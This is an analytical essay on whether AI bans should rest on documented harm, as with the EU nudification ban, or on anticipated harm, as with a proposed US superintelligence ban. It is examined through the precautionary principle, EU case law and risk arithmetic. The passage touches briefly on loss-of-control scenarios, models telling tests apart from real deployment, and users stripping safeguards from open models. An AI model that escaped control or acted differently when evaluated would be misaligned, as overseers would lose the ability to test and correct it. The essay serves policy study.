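# Documented harm and anticipated harm as grounds for banning AI

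## What is the difference between banning AI for harm done and for harm feared?

Governments usually justify banning an AI system on the grounds that systems of that kind have already hurt people, or that officials expect them to. Two measures from the second half of 2026 show the difference.

A European Union ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers had called for the ban after people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to make such images, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*.

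In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. The supporters Cappelletti quotes fear a loss of human control that has not happened, and they cite no victims.

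### Harm and risk

The philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest" (quoted in Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert, 2024, *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*). Almost any loss fits that definition, so officials use lists of specific harms. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) list injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of the laws that protect them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. They count psychological injury as injury to health, and damage to reputation as a breach of rights. By this list, a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image has been harmed, even without physical injury.

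Risk is a different quantity. In the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it combines the probability that a harm will occur with the severity of that harm. The Act does not fix a formula, but the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose one practice kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, but the evidence for the two figures is very different. Anyone can check the first figure by counting deaths, while the second depends almost entirely on an estimate of probability. If the disaster has never occurred, there are no past cases from which to calculate that probability.

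Perset and Aranda distinguish actual harm from potential harm. They define an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. The debate over bans depends on what people can prove, so it requires slightly different terms. *Documented harm* is an injury or rights violation that has happened to identifiable people and that someone has recorded in a form others can check. *Anticipated harm* is harm that has not happened but that someone predicts from theory, tests, trends or comparable cases.

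Some harm is neither documented nor merely anticipated, because it has already happened but has been recorded poorly or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, finds ample documentation that people use AI for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Cocito and colleagues, drawing on the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, argue that people sense that something is wrong before they can name it. A regulator may receive complaints about odd hiring patterns before anyone identifies a biased algorithm, and a rule that admits only familiar categories of harm will miss problems at that stage.

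Writers on AI policy also sometimes use "risk" for harm that has already happened. In *The terminology of AI regulation*, Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu give Amazon's recruiting tool, which favoured male candidates over female ones, as a clear example of AI risk. But by their own account, the tool had already done harm by reinforcing discrimination.

### Use bans and capability bans

Bans also differ in what they forbid. A *use ban* forbids applying AI to a given purpose, such as making intimate images of people without their consent. A *capability ban* forbids building or holding a system that can do certain things, whatever it is used for. The Sanders–Casar bill is a capability ban, since its definition of superintelligence covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, regardless of the owner's purpose.

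Use bans tend to go with documented harm because a record of harm describes an act in which somebody used a system on somebody else. A legislator who starts from such records will naturally forbid the act but not the technology, since a film studio may want the same image generator for lawful work. The superintelligence bill is based on a fear of "loss of control", which Bengio and colleagues describe as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A use ban wouldn't address this fear, because it restricts users and no user would be in charge of the system. Anyone who takes the fear seriously will therefore want to stop the system from existing.

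This pairing often fails, though. Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited certain practices of manipulation, exploitation, surveillance and social control. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that they are banned because they "inherently violate fundamental rights". That argument concerns the nature of the practices, so it would hold even before they had harmed anyone. A government can therefore ban a use because of anticipated harm.

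Lawmakers can also restrict a capability after victims have appeared, and the nudification ban partly does so. The provision Jarovsky quotes covers placing a system on the market and putting it into service, as well as using it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, adds that providers may not put AI systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. A company can therefore break the law by failing to stop its image generator from undressing people, even if it never intended that use. The rule is still not a full capability ban, because a model that could produce the images remains lawful if its safeguards are good enough to prevent them.

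### The parties to the dispute

Catastrophic-risk advocates want limits on AI chiefly because future systems could cause mass death or permanent loss of human control. Sanders told the Associated Press that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". People who hold this view cannot accept waiting for victims before acting. During the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, an article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that "ideally we will never have evidence of such catastrophes happening in the wild".

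People who object to what AI does now, rather than to what it may do later, have two distinct complaints. One, made by rights critics, is that AI systems violate people's rights. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, made this kind of argument about the Grok images when he told Politico, in a remark that BABL AI repeats, "It’s clearly a harm that was envisaged to be banned". This complaint doesn't depend on the technology working badly. A nudification tool that works perfectly does more damage than a clumsy one because viewers believe the picture.

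Reliability critics object that AI systems fail while people trust them. According to Coleman and colleagues, people overestimate what a system can do, assume its predictions are accurate and just, and rely on them in medicine, law or finance, where mistakes do tangible damage. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Better engineering could in principle satisfy reliability critics, but greater accuracy would not satisfy someone who objects to surveillance itself. Reliability critics also object to catastrophic-risk advocates' talk of superhuman machines, which they suspect encourages the overestimation that causes present harm. Rights critics need not share this objection.

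A person can make either complaint and still favour acting before anyone is harmed. Coleman and colleagues themselves conclude that regulators should focus on risks to prevent serious harms.

A third camp opposes regulation, or at least wants much less of it, and uses the demand for evidence against both of the others. Michael Schwarz, then Microsoft's chief economist, told a World Economic Forum summit in 2023, "We shouldn’t regulate AI until we see some meaningful harm", a remark Cocito and colleagues quote at the start of their article. He argued that there has to be "a little bit of harm" before anyone can see what the real problem is. This argument is easy to use against catastrophic-risk advocates, because the catastrophe they fear has not occurred. Even where present-day AI has victims, opponents of regulation can tell its critics that the harm is not yet "meaningful", because the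 victims are too few or the data on prevalence are too thin. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the data often are too thin.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, regard the demand for evidence as a familiar tactic, writing that industries called for "evidence-based policy" to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. Cigarettes had already killed many people by 1965, while most of the damage from climate change still lay ahead in 1985. Industries therefore used the same rhetoric to resist regulation of both documented and anticipated harm.

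Despite this history, some such demands may be honest. Casper and colleagues call evidence irreplaceable and object only to setting the standard so high that governments systematically neglect some risks. They want regulators to begin with rules that produce evidence. The case for such rules is especially strong for AI because, according to Bengio and colleagues, companies keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, safety problems and internal test results. Opponents who ask for proof may therefore be asking for evidence that only the industry can supply.

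### The problem of timing

Everyone in this dispute faces a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. Society can control a technology while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. In Collingridge's words, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

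*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and that its effects become visible only after firms have built it into products and sold them widely, and people have arranged their lives around them. By then the technology is harder to control because some groups have an interest in keeping it. With some AI models, much of the control is lost on the day they are released. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards.

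A legislature that waits for documented harm bans a system late, when it may already be in wide use. The EU did this with nudification, adding it to the AI Act's prohibitions after the tools had spread faster than the original law's negotiators expected. Acting on anticipated harm allows an earlier ban, but the legislature must then write a legal definition of a system that nobody has examined.

Experience refutes the dilemma in its literal form, which would make it impossible to control any technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of car exhaust. Countries began to clean it up only after putting millions of dirty cars on the road, but regulation did catch up. It helped that chemists understand how the pollutants behave, even when the engine is new. Civilian nuclear power lacked that advantage, and Collingridge thought it the strongest case of the dilemma. Yet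 the article judges its safety record remarkably good outside Chernobyl, where about 35 people died soon after the accident and a projected 4,000 will die early of cancer. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, and a small number of competent organisations ran the plants.

AI only partly resembles the successful cases. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits the number of developers a government would have to watch, much as with nuclear plants. But the article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, a description that closely fits general-purpose AI. The article also counts letting regulation lag and then catch up as a success only where the delay does not lead to sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Catastrophic-risk advocates deny that superintelligence would leave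 time to catch up. Society can recover from most of the harms that rights and reliability critics record more easily than the victims can, since victims may never get an image taken back.

Collingridge also proposed remedies for his dilemma. Genus and Stirling note that later writers have taken up one of them, preferring decisions that people can correct if they prove mistaken, but undervalue others, such as keeping several technical options open. This advice does not automatically favour either side in a dispute over bans, because although lawmakers can repeal a ban and cannot undo a catastrophe, bad rules can also become entrenched.

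Bengio and colleagues call the current form of this problem for AI the "evidence dilemma". They write that governments that act too early risk locking in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm proof "can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary" and that delay could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt ahead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted that wording. The 2026 introduction warns instead that early measures may be "ineffective or even harmful" and that delay can leave society vulnerable. The newer text thus treats premature rules as potentially more damaging, and no longer says explicitly that delay could make mitigation impossible.

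The evidence dilemma also differs from Collingridge's, which assumes that knowledge arrives eventually, though too late to change the technology easily. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities that change quickly and evidence about their effects that accumulates slowly, so a finding about one generation of systems may reach lawmakers when developers have moved on to the next. Testing before release does not close this gap, because test results do not reliably predict what happens in use, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment.

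In the 2026 report, the dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. The report finds robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but it has to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which are the least understood, and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Much of what rights critics complain about therefore falls outside its scope. It makes no policy recommendations and takes no position on whether acting too early is a worse mistake than acting too late.

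## What does the precautionary principle say, and how much evidence does it ask for?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before its existence or size is scientifically certain. Each rule takes a position on whether a government facing uncertain danger should act or wait, a question Bengio and colleagues leave open. The idea grew out of environmental policy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for it was dissatisfaction that people had ignored early warnings and so allowed damage that timely action could have avoided. The rules differ a good deal in how much they demand.

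### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a 1992 conference. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against them.

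This wording rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it does not require action. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people who take no precautions still comply, so long as they do not use that excuse. A government could still decline to act because the measure was too expensive. Applied to AI, Principle 15 would not by itself justify a ban, but it would count against Michael Schwarz's advice to hold off regulating until there is "some meaningful harm", at least where the threat was serious and the remedy cost-effective.

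The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, which came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists, is a stronger version. It covers any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", and says people should take precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. It drops the requirements that the damage be serious and the measures cost-effective, and it makes taking those measures a duty. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

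The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows the answer, because the side that has to prove its case then loses. Suppose scientists cannot say whether a new AI model is dangerous. On the same evidence, the developer may release the model if opponents have to prove it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it is safe.

Turner and Hartzell find the Wingspread wording too vague to apply. It does not specify who must take precautionary measures or pay for them, or what counts as a "threat of harm". On the loosest reading, the slightest sign of possible harm counts as a threat, so every risky activity qualifies. A stricter reading would require some preliminary evidence, but somebody would have to decide how much. The more evidence a regulator demands before recognising a threat, the less often the rule will apply to the uncertain cases its drafters wrote it for.

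### Three parts of any version

The philosopher Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), found the same structure in every version of the principle. In Turner and Hartzell's summary, it has three parts. The *damage condition* specifies the harmful effect that an activity might have. The *knowledge condition* specifies how much people must know about the causal link between the activity and the effect. The *remedy* specifies what to do when both conditions hold, and can range from funding research to stopping the activity.

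Manson's scheme also fits bans whose authors never mention precaution. The table applies it to the two declarations, the EU's nudification ban, and the Sanders–Casar bill on superintelligence.

| Rule | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
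| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautionary measures; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| EU nudification ban (use ban) | Realistic sexual or intimate images of a person without consent | People have already used AI systems to make them | Forbid the use, and the sale of systems without adequate safeguards |
| Sanders–Casar bill (capability ban) | Loss of human control, or human extinction | Prediction, with no agreed probability | Forbid superintelligence permanently |

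The nudification ban hardly needs a precautionary principle, because the software has already harmed people and it is clear how. The ban relies on precaution only when it covers a company whose image generator lacks safeguards but hasn't yet been used to undress anyone. Even then, lawmakers can point to what people have done with similar products.

The dispute over the superintelligence bill is entirely about the knowledge condition, and the bill's supporters disagree on how to specify it. Sanders said a superintelligence "could" act independently of human control. Scholz went beyond possibility and called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path, which is a much stronger claim and needs much stronger evidence.

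Manson used the name "catastrophe principle" for a version of the precautionary principle that covers catastrophic damage and requires only that the damage be possible. He objected that the precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, an objection that resembles a standard reply to Pascal's wager. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough reason to ban superintelligence, it is also enough reason to reject the ban, which might, for all anyone knows, lead to some other disaster. Supporters of the bill therefore need to show that the danger is more than conceivable.

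Turner and Hartzell also see a difficulty in choosing a precaution, which may mean abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing its extent or repairing it afterwards. A regulator must understand the causes of the harm to choose the most effective option, and the uncertainty prevents this. Abstaining avoids part of this difficulty, because people can decide not to build a superintelligence without knowing how it would escape control. But legislators would still have to know which systems are dangerous enough to forbid.

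### The evidence that European law demands

Neither declaration specifies how much evidence is needed. European institutions have had to do so because companies challenge their bans in court. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires officials to first identify a potentially dangerous effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation of it as possible. They may rely on the principle if the evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty.

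A full assessment has four stages. Scientists identify the hazard, describe the nature and severity of its effects, estimate how many people or how much of the environment it will reach, and combine the results into an estimate of risk. Officials should attempt all four, but they can act even if gaps remain. The Commission says nobody should use the lack of a proven causal link, or of a figure for the probability of harm, to justify inaction. Officials should also take account of a minority scientific opinion if those who hold it are credible and reputable.

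Authorities then choose a measure under the ordinary rules of risk management. It must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen and must not aim at zero risk. They must compare the benefits and costs of acting and not acting, although public health takes priority over economic considerations. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response to a potential risk. In other cases a ban is disproportionate, and authorities should consider lesser measures such as tighter controls or reduced exposure.

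Precautionary measures are also provisional. They last as long as the data remain inadequate and the risk seems too high to impose on society. They do not need a fixed end date, but research has to continue so that new findings can bring them to an end.

The Commission puts the burden of proof on producers in far fewer cases than Wingspread does. EU law already makes producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives prove that their products are safe before selling them. For other products, regulators may shift the burden to the producer only case by case. *The precautionary principle*, the EU's summary on EUR-Lex, adds that they cannot extend this to all products.

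The Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, applied these ideas in September 2002 in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, had banned four antibiotics that farmers put in animal feed to speed growth. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to humans, leaving doctors without some of their medicines. Nobody had proved the link. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban.

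The scientific advice favoured Pfizer. Segnana (2002) reports in *The Precautionary Principle* that even the Danish study behind the ban found no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotic on people. The EU's own scientific committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It said a full assessment would need quantitative evidence of how far resistance spreads from livestock. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, which the committee said added no new information.

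The court set a minimum standard of evidence. Authorities may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that no one has scientifically verified. On the same day, the Court of First Instance ruled on another of the four antibiotics in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which requires the risk to be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time".

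Pfizer nevertheless lost, because the judges held that the Council did not have to wait for harm. Waiting, they said, would leave the principle "devoid of purpose". Three studies supported a link between the feed additive and resistance in humans. Researchers had observed antibiotic resistance worldwide, and the court called this resistance "virtually irreversible". In the court's view, scientists advise on the size of a risk and elected authorities decide how much risk is acceptable. Judges will overturn that decision only for a manifest error.

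The court limited its deference by requiring authorities to examine the case carefully and impartially, including their scientific committee's reasoning, before departing from the committee's opinion (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002, reprinting the court's press release). According to Segnana, they must also give reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion they reject.

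### A capability ban under the Pfizer test

If the EU passed a law like the Sanders–Casar bill and an AI developer challenged it, the EU would have to name the harm, produce an independent scientific assessment, cite data connecting the harm to the banned systems, and explain why lesser measures would not be enough. It would not have to show that anyone had already been harmed or give a numerical probability of harm.

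The hardest part would be getting data, because no one can study a superintelligence until someone has built it. In *Pfizer*, the antibiotic was already on the market and resistant bacteria already existed, so the doubt concerned how far resistance passed from animals to people and how much it mattered. Lawyers for the EU could cite *Alpharma*, in which the court let the Council ban bacitracin zinc without a committee opinion on that product, because research on similar antibiotics already pointed to a risk. They would argue that research on today's models can likewise point to a risk from more capable ones. The developer would reply that a superintelligence is unlike today's models because, by definition, it exceeds human ability.

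A thought experiment alone would probably fail this test as "mere conjecture". An independent assessment that drew on laboratory studies of existing models would have a fair chance of passing, since the court reviews only for manifest error. Scientists would not all have to agree. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a law article on AI, cites a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling on hormones in meat that lets governments rely in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". The bill's permanence would be harder to defend, because the European Commission expects officials to review precautionary measures as knowledge improves. A ban that lasted until developers could demonstrate control would fit the Commission's guidelines much better.

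### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle cannot guide anyone, because every course of action carries some risk. In a line that Druzin and colleagues quote, he wrote that the principle threatens "to be paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

The Wingspread rule counts against both building superintelligence and banning it, because each raises a threat of harm. If the system would have found new treatments, a ban means some patients will die for lack of them, and if only cautious countries obey the ban, a reckless developer may get there first. These causal links are unproven, but the rule does not require proof. Turner and Hartzell describe a similar conflict over genetically modified crops, where some people fear for the environment if farmers plant them and others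 fear hunger if they do not.

According to Sunstein, the principle nevertheless seems to give clear answers because people focus on the risks that come easily to mind, often those of a new technology, and overlook the risks of doing without it. A defender of Wingspread might answer that the burden of proof falls only on whoever wants to change something, which would exempt a ban on systems that do not yet exist. This breaks the deadlock, but it assumes that present conditions are safer than the alternatives, which is part of the dispute.

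The objection does not apply to the Rio wording, which only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action. It applies fully to a rule that requires action against any threat, however small or speculative. The three replies below all restrict the principle to fewer cases.

### Three replies

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, defended a limited rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It relies on *maximin*, the strategy of comparing the worst outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general policy maximin is absurd, since the worst outcome of crossing a street is death. Gardiner, building on conditions that John Rawls had proposed, restricted it to decisions that meet four:

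- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that fanciful disasters do not count.

A superintelligence ban arguably meets maximin's condition that reliable probabilities be unavailable, since experts' estimates are opinions and differ widely. But advocates who invoke this condition cannot also follow Scholz in calling catastrophe the most likely outcome, because that claim relies on a probability. Anyone who makes that claim has an ordinary argument from expected harm and does not need maximin.

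It is harder to establish that people are indifferent to further gains. A healthy person in a rich country may be content with existing AI, while someone with an incurable disease may care very much about what a more capable system could discover. The ban comes closer to meeting this condition if the narrower systems it would leave legal can deliver most of the benefits.

Human extinction is plainly unacceptable, but maximin also requires considering the worst outcome of the ban. If that outcome is slower progress, maximin clearly favors the ban. If it is a secret project by a government that ignores the ban, both options may end in the same catastrophe, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The realism condition raises the question in *Pfizer* again, because somebody must decide whether the evidence makes loss of control a credible threat. Gardiner's rule thus avoids paralysis, but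 it supports a superintelligence ban only for those who already accept several disputed claims about AI. It does not strengthen the case for the nudification ban, where the harm is well known and not catastrophic.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), kept the principle's wider scope and added a requirement of *proportionality*, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule out that precaution. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

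Steel's main example was climate change. Under one version of the precautionary principle, governments should restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. Greenhouse gas emissions meet that condition. A moderate carbon tax does not, because there is no comparable mechanism by which it could cause one. This version therefore recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

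For superintelligence, the answer depends on how strictly one defines a plausible mechanism. A loose definition would admit theoretical accounts of how a system might escape control, but it would probably also admit the claim that a ban would drive development into secret military laboratories. A strict definition might exclude both. Advocates of the ban need a standard that the first mechanism meets and the second does not, and it is unsettled whether the evidence allows one. They also have to apply that standard equally, so that nobody demands proof of one mechanism while accepting speculation about the other.

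The bill may also be inefficient, since a licensing system or a temporary halt might give as much protection with fewer restrictions. The nudification ban is more efficient because it exempts image generators that have adequate safeguards.

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein attacks strong versions of the precautionary principle but accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For such risks, he writes in a passage quoted by Druzin and colleagues, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". Regulators should still choose the cheapest way to achieve their goal, but they need not show that the goal is worth the cost, as cost–benefit analysis would require.

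Critics of AI regulation often cite *Laws of Fear*, but Druzin and colleagues are right that it supports them less than they suggest. The book's Anti-Catastrophe Principle supports acting on a credible risk of extinction, but it supports a ban only if no cheaper measure would provide the same margin of safety. It does not specify what makes an unquantified risk credible.

### Repeated exposure to ruin

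In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues distinguished between ordinary harm, which a society can recover from, and *ruin*, which is total and permanent. They recommended normal risk management for harm that stays local, but argued mathematically that even a small probability of ruin that could spread through a whole system is unacceptable if people keep taking the risk.

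The reasoning comes from gambling. A player who stakes everything on each bet may have excellent odds every time and will still go broke eventually, because a single loss ends the game. If the chance of ruin each year is p, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − p. Surviving n years means surviving every one of them, so:

chance of ruin within n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 1% risk of ruin each year becomes a risk of about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99^100) and about 95% over 300 years. The risk keeps approaching certainty for as long as the exposure lasts. A regulator who looked at each year separately would see only a 1% risk and might approve the activity every time.

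The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the annual risk does not fall quickly. If safety research halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance of ruin would never reach 2%. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. At a constant one chance in 10,000 a year, the risk over a century is about 1%.

A less obvious assumption is that each year brings an independent chance of disaster. This fits asteroid strikes better than AI. Suppose "1%" expresses doubt about whether superintelligence is dangerous at all, with a 99% chance that every such system is safe and a 1% chance that the first one is fatal. Running these systems for a century would then carry a total risk of 1%, because the first year would show which possibility is true. Uncertainty about AI is probably of both kinds. Each new design may carry its own risks, but much of the doubt concerns facts common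 to all designs.

The probability of ruin that the argument starts from must also be established separately. Almost any activity, including a ban, could conceivably lead to ruin, so if any chance above zero were enough, the argument would rule out almost everything. Taleb and colleagues avoided this by limiting their rule to threats that can spread through a whole system. They applied it to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power, as long as its accidents remain local. A self-copying AI that acted across the internet would be a systemic threat in their sense, but someone would still have to show that it could exist and that people could not contain it.

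If those premises hold, partial measures look weak. A rule that cut a constant annual risk of ruin from 1% to 0.5% would still leave a 39% chance of it over a century. This is a real argument for a ban over regulation, provided the ban works, because a ban that some developers evaded would also leave part of the risk in place.

### A duty to regulate AI

Most of these writers ask when precaution is reasonable, but Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They say scientists dispute whether this threat exists, and that the precautionary principle is meant for such cases. They also argue that the principle covers more than the environment, because treaties on chemicals and biotechnology apply it to human health and the Rio Declaration placed human beings at the centre of its concerns.

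They next argue that AI meets the Rio threshold of "serious or irreversible damage", relying on the alarm of many leading AI experts. They also compare states today with the small island nations in the 1991 climate negotiations, whose representative said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

They then have to show that precaution is required, not just permitted. They rely mainly on a 2011 opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that states must take precautions over the mining contractors they sponsor wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. They also cite *Tătar v. Romania*, in which the European Court of Human Rights invoked the precautionary principle in finding that Romania had failed to assess industrial risks seriously. Finally, they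 rely on the right to life, largely because human rights tribunals can hear complaints and it may be hard to find another court with jurisdiction over a threat from AI.

The derivation is weakest where it extends precaution from the environment to AI and, in the same step, turns a permission to act into a duty. Sources cited in the article's own notes contradict the claim that precaution is a general principle of international law. A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as such a principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst held in 2007 that in general international law it covers only the environment. The cases that impose a duty concern the seabed, pollution and EU product safety. *Tătar* arose from a gold mine where a cyanide spill had already happened, so it is poor support for a duty to act before any accident.

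The factual step is also weakly supported. Experts' alarm shows what they believe, but a court would want to know their grounds. Druzin and colleagues write that more than a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of human extinction at 10% or higher. But their notes cite two surveys, one of researchers in natural language processing and another by AI Impacts, so the two figures may well describe different people. Druzin and colleagues also rely on a more modest premise, a general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". That would not satisfy the court in *Pfizer*, which refused to treat zero risk as the standard.

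Even if every step succeeded, the result would be a duty to take appropriate measures, which a state could meet with licensing or mandatory testing. The article comes closest to a capability ban when it proposes that governments refuse to authorise AI products until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence. It finds a precedent in the UN's World Charter for Nature (1982), under which activities "should not proceed" where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. The practical reason for the proposal is that developers hold most of the relevant information. But it depends on reversing the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt that reading in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina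 and Uruguay over pulp mills.

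## Why do rights and reliability critics want bans to rest on recorded victims?

Every version of the precautionary principle requires somebody to decide how much evidence of danger is enough. Many rights and reliability critics would start from the people AI has already hurt. Few of them treat this as a strict rule, and most write more about priorities than about bans. Their four main reasons concern knowledge, legitimacy, justice and attention. A person can accept one without the others, and they do not all support the same policies.

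### Knowledge

When a harm has been recorded, officials can find out how it happened, who was responsible and what would have prevented it. In the Grok case, an image generator produced undressed images of real people at users' request. Lawmakers could name the user and the provider as responsible and require a specific remedy. Nobody can yet say which design for superintelligence would escape control, which company would build it or which safeguard would stop it.

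Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes this argument with the examples of facial recognition, which can track people and limit their freedoms, and image generators, which can fabricate events. Researchers have studied such harms rigorously and proposed remedies, whereas in forecasts of the distant future "the unknowns grow exponentially". The remedies it cites, such as the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI, are voluntary principles. They suggest that people know what to ask for, but they do not show that a ban would work.

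According to one account from reliability critics, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), exaggerated claims about AI encourage armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and people who do not know the technology then accept its mistakes. If this is right, the remedy is to restrict the uses in which mistakes are dangerous, because a ban on far more powerful AI would leave current systems in use.

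These critics also look for a responsible party when an AI system does something unexpected. Boyan Milanov, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, holds companies responsible for "rogue" behaviour when they fail to implement standard cybersecurity protocols. According to the summary of the institute's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and points to established methods of risk assessment. But engineers use those methods on aircraft and power stations before any accident. Khlaaf is therefore objecting to a lack of analysis, and a ban based on proper analysis could answer that objection without any recorded victims.

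The argument from knowledge thus supports basing bans on harms that people understand, which can include harms that have not yet happened. The judges in *Pfizer* relied on studies of how resistance spreads, without waiting for patients to fall ill. The Noema essay accepts that people should forecast near-term developments and discuss their potential harms. Conversely, officials learn very little from some real victims, because an applicant whom a biased program rejects may never learn why.

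### Legitimacy

Anyone a government restricts can fairly ask for a reason they can check. A company can examine a record of harm and dispute it in court, but it can only question the assumptions behind a forecast.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed this concern in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed the claim in their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI's effects will probably resemble those of previous technologies. Thompson agreed that AI would change the job market slowly, but he thought its dangers were abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling some products.

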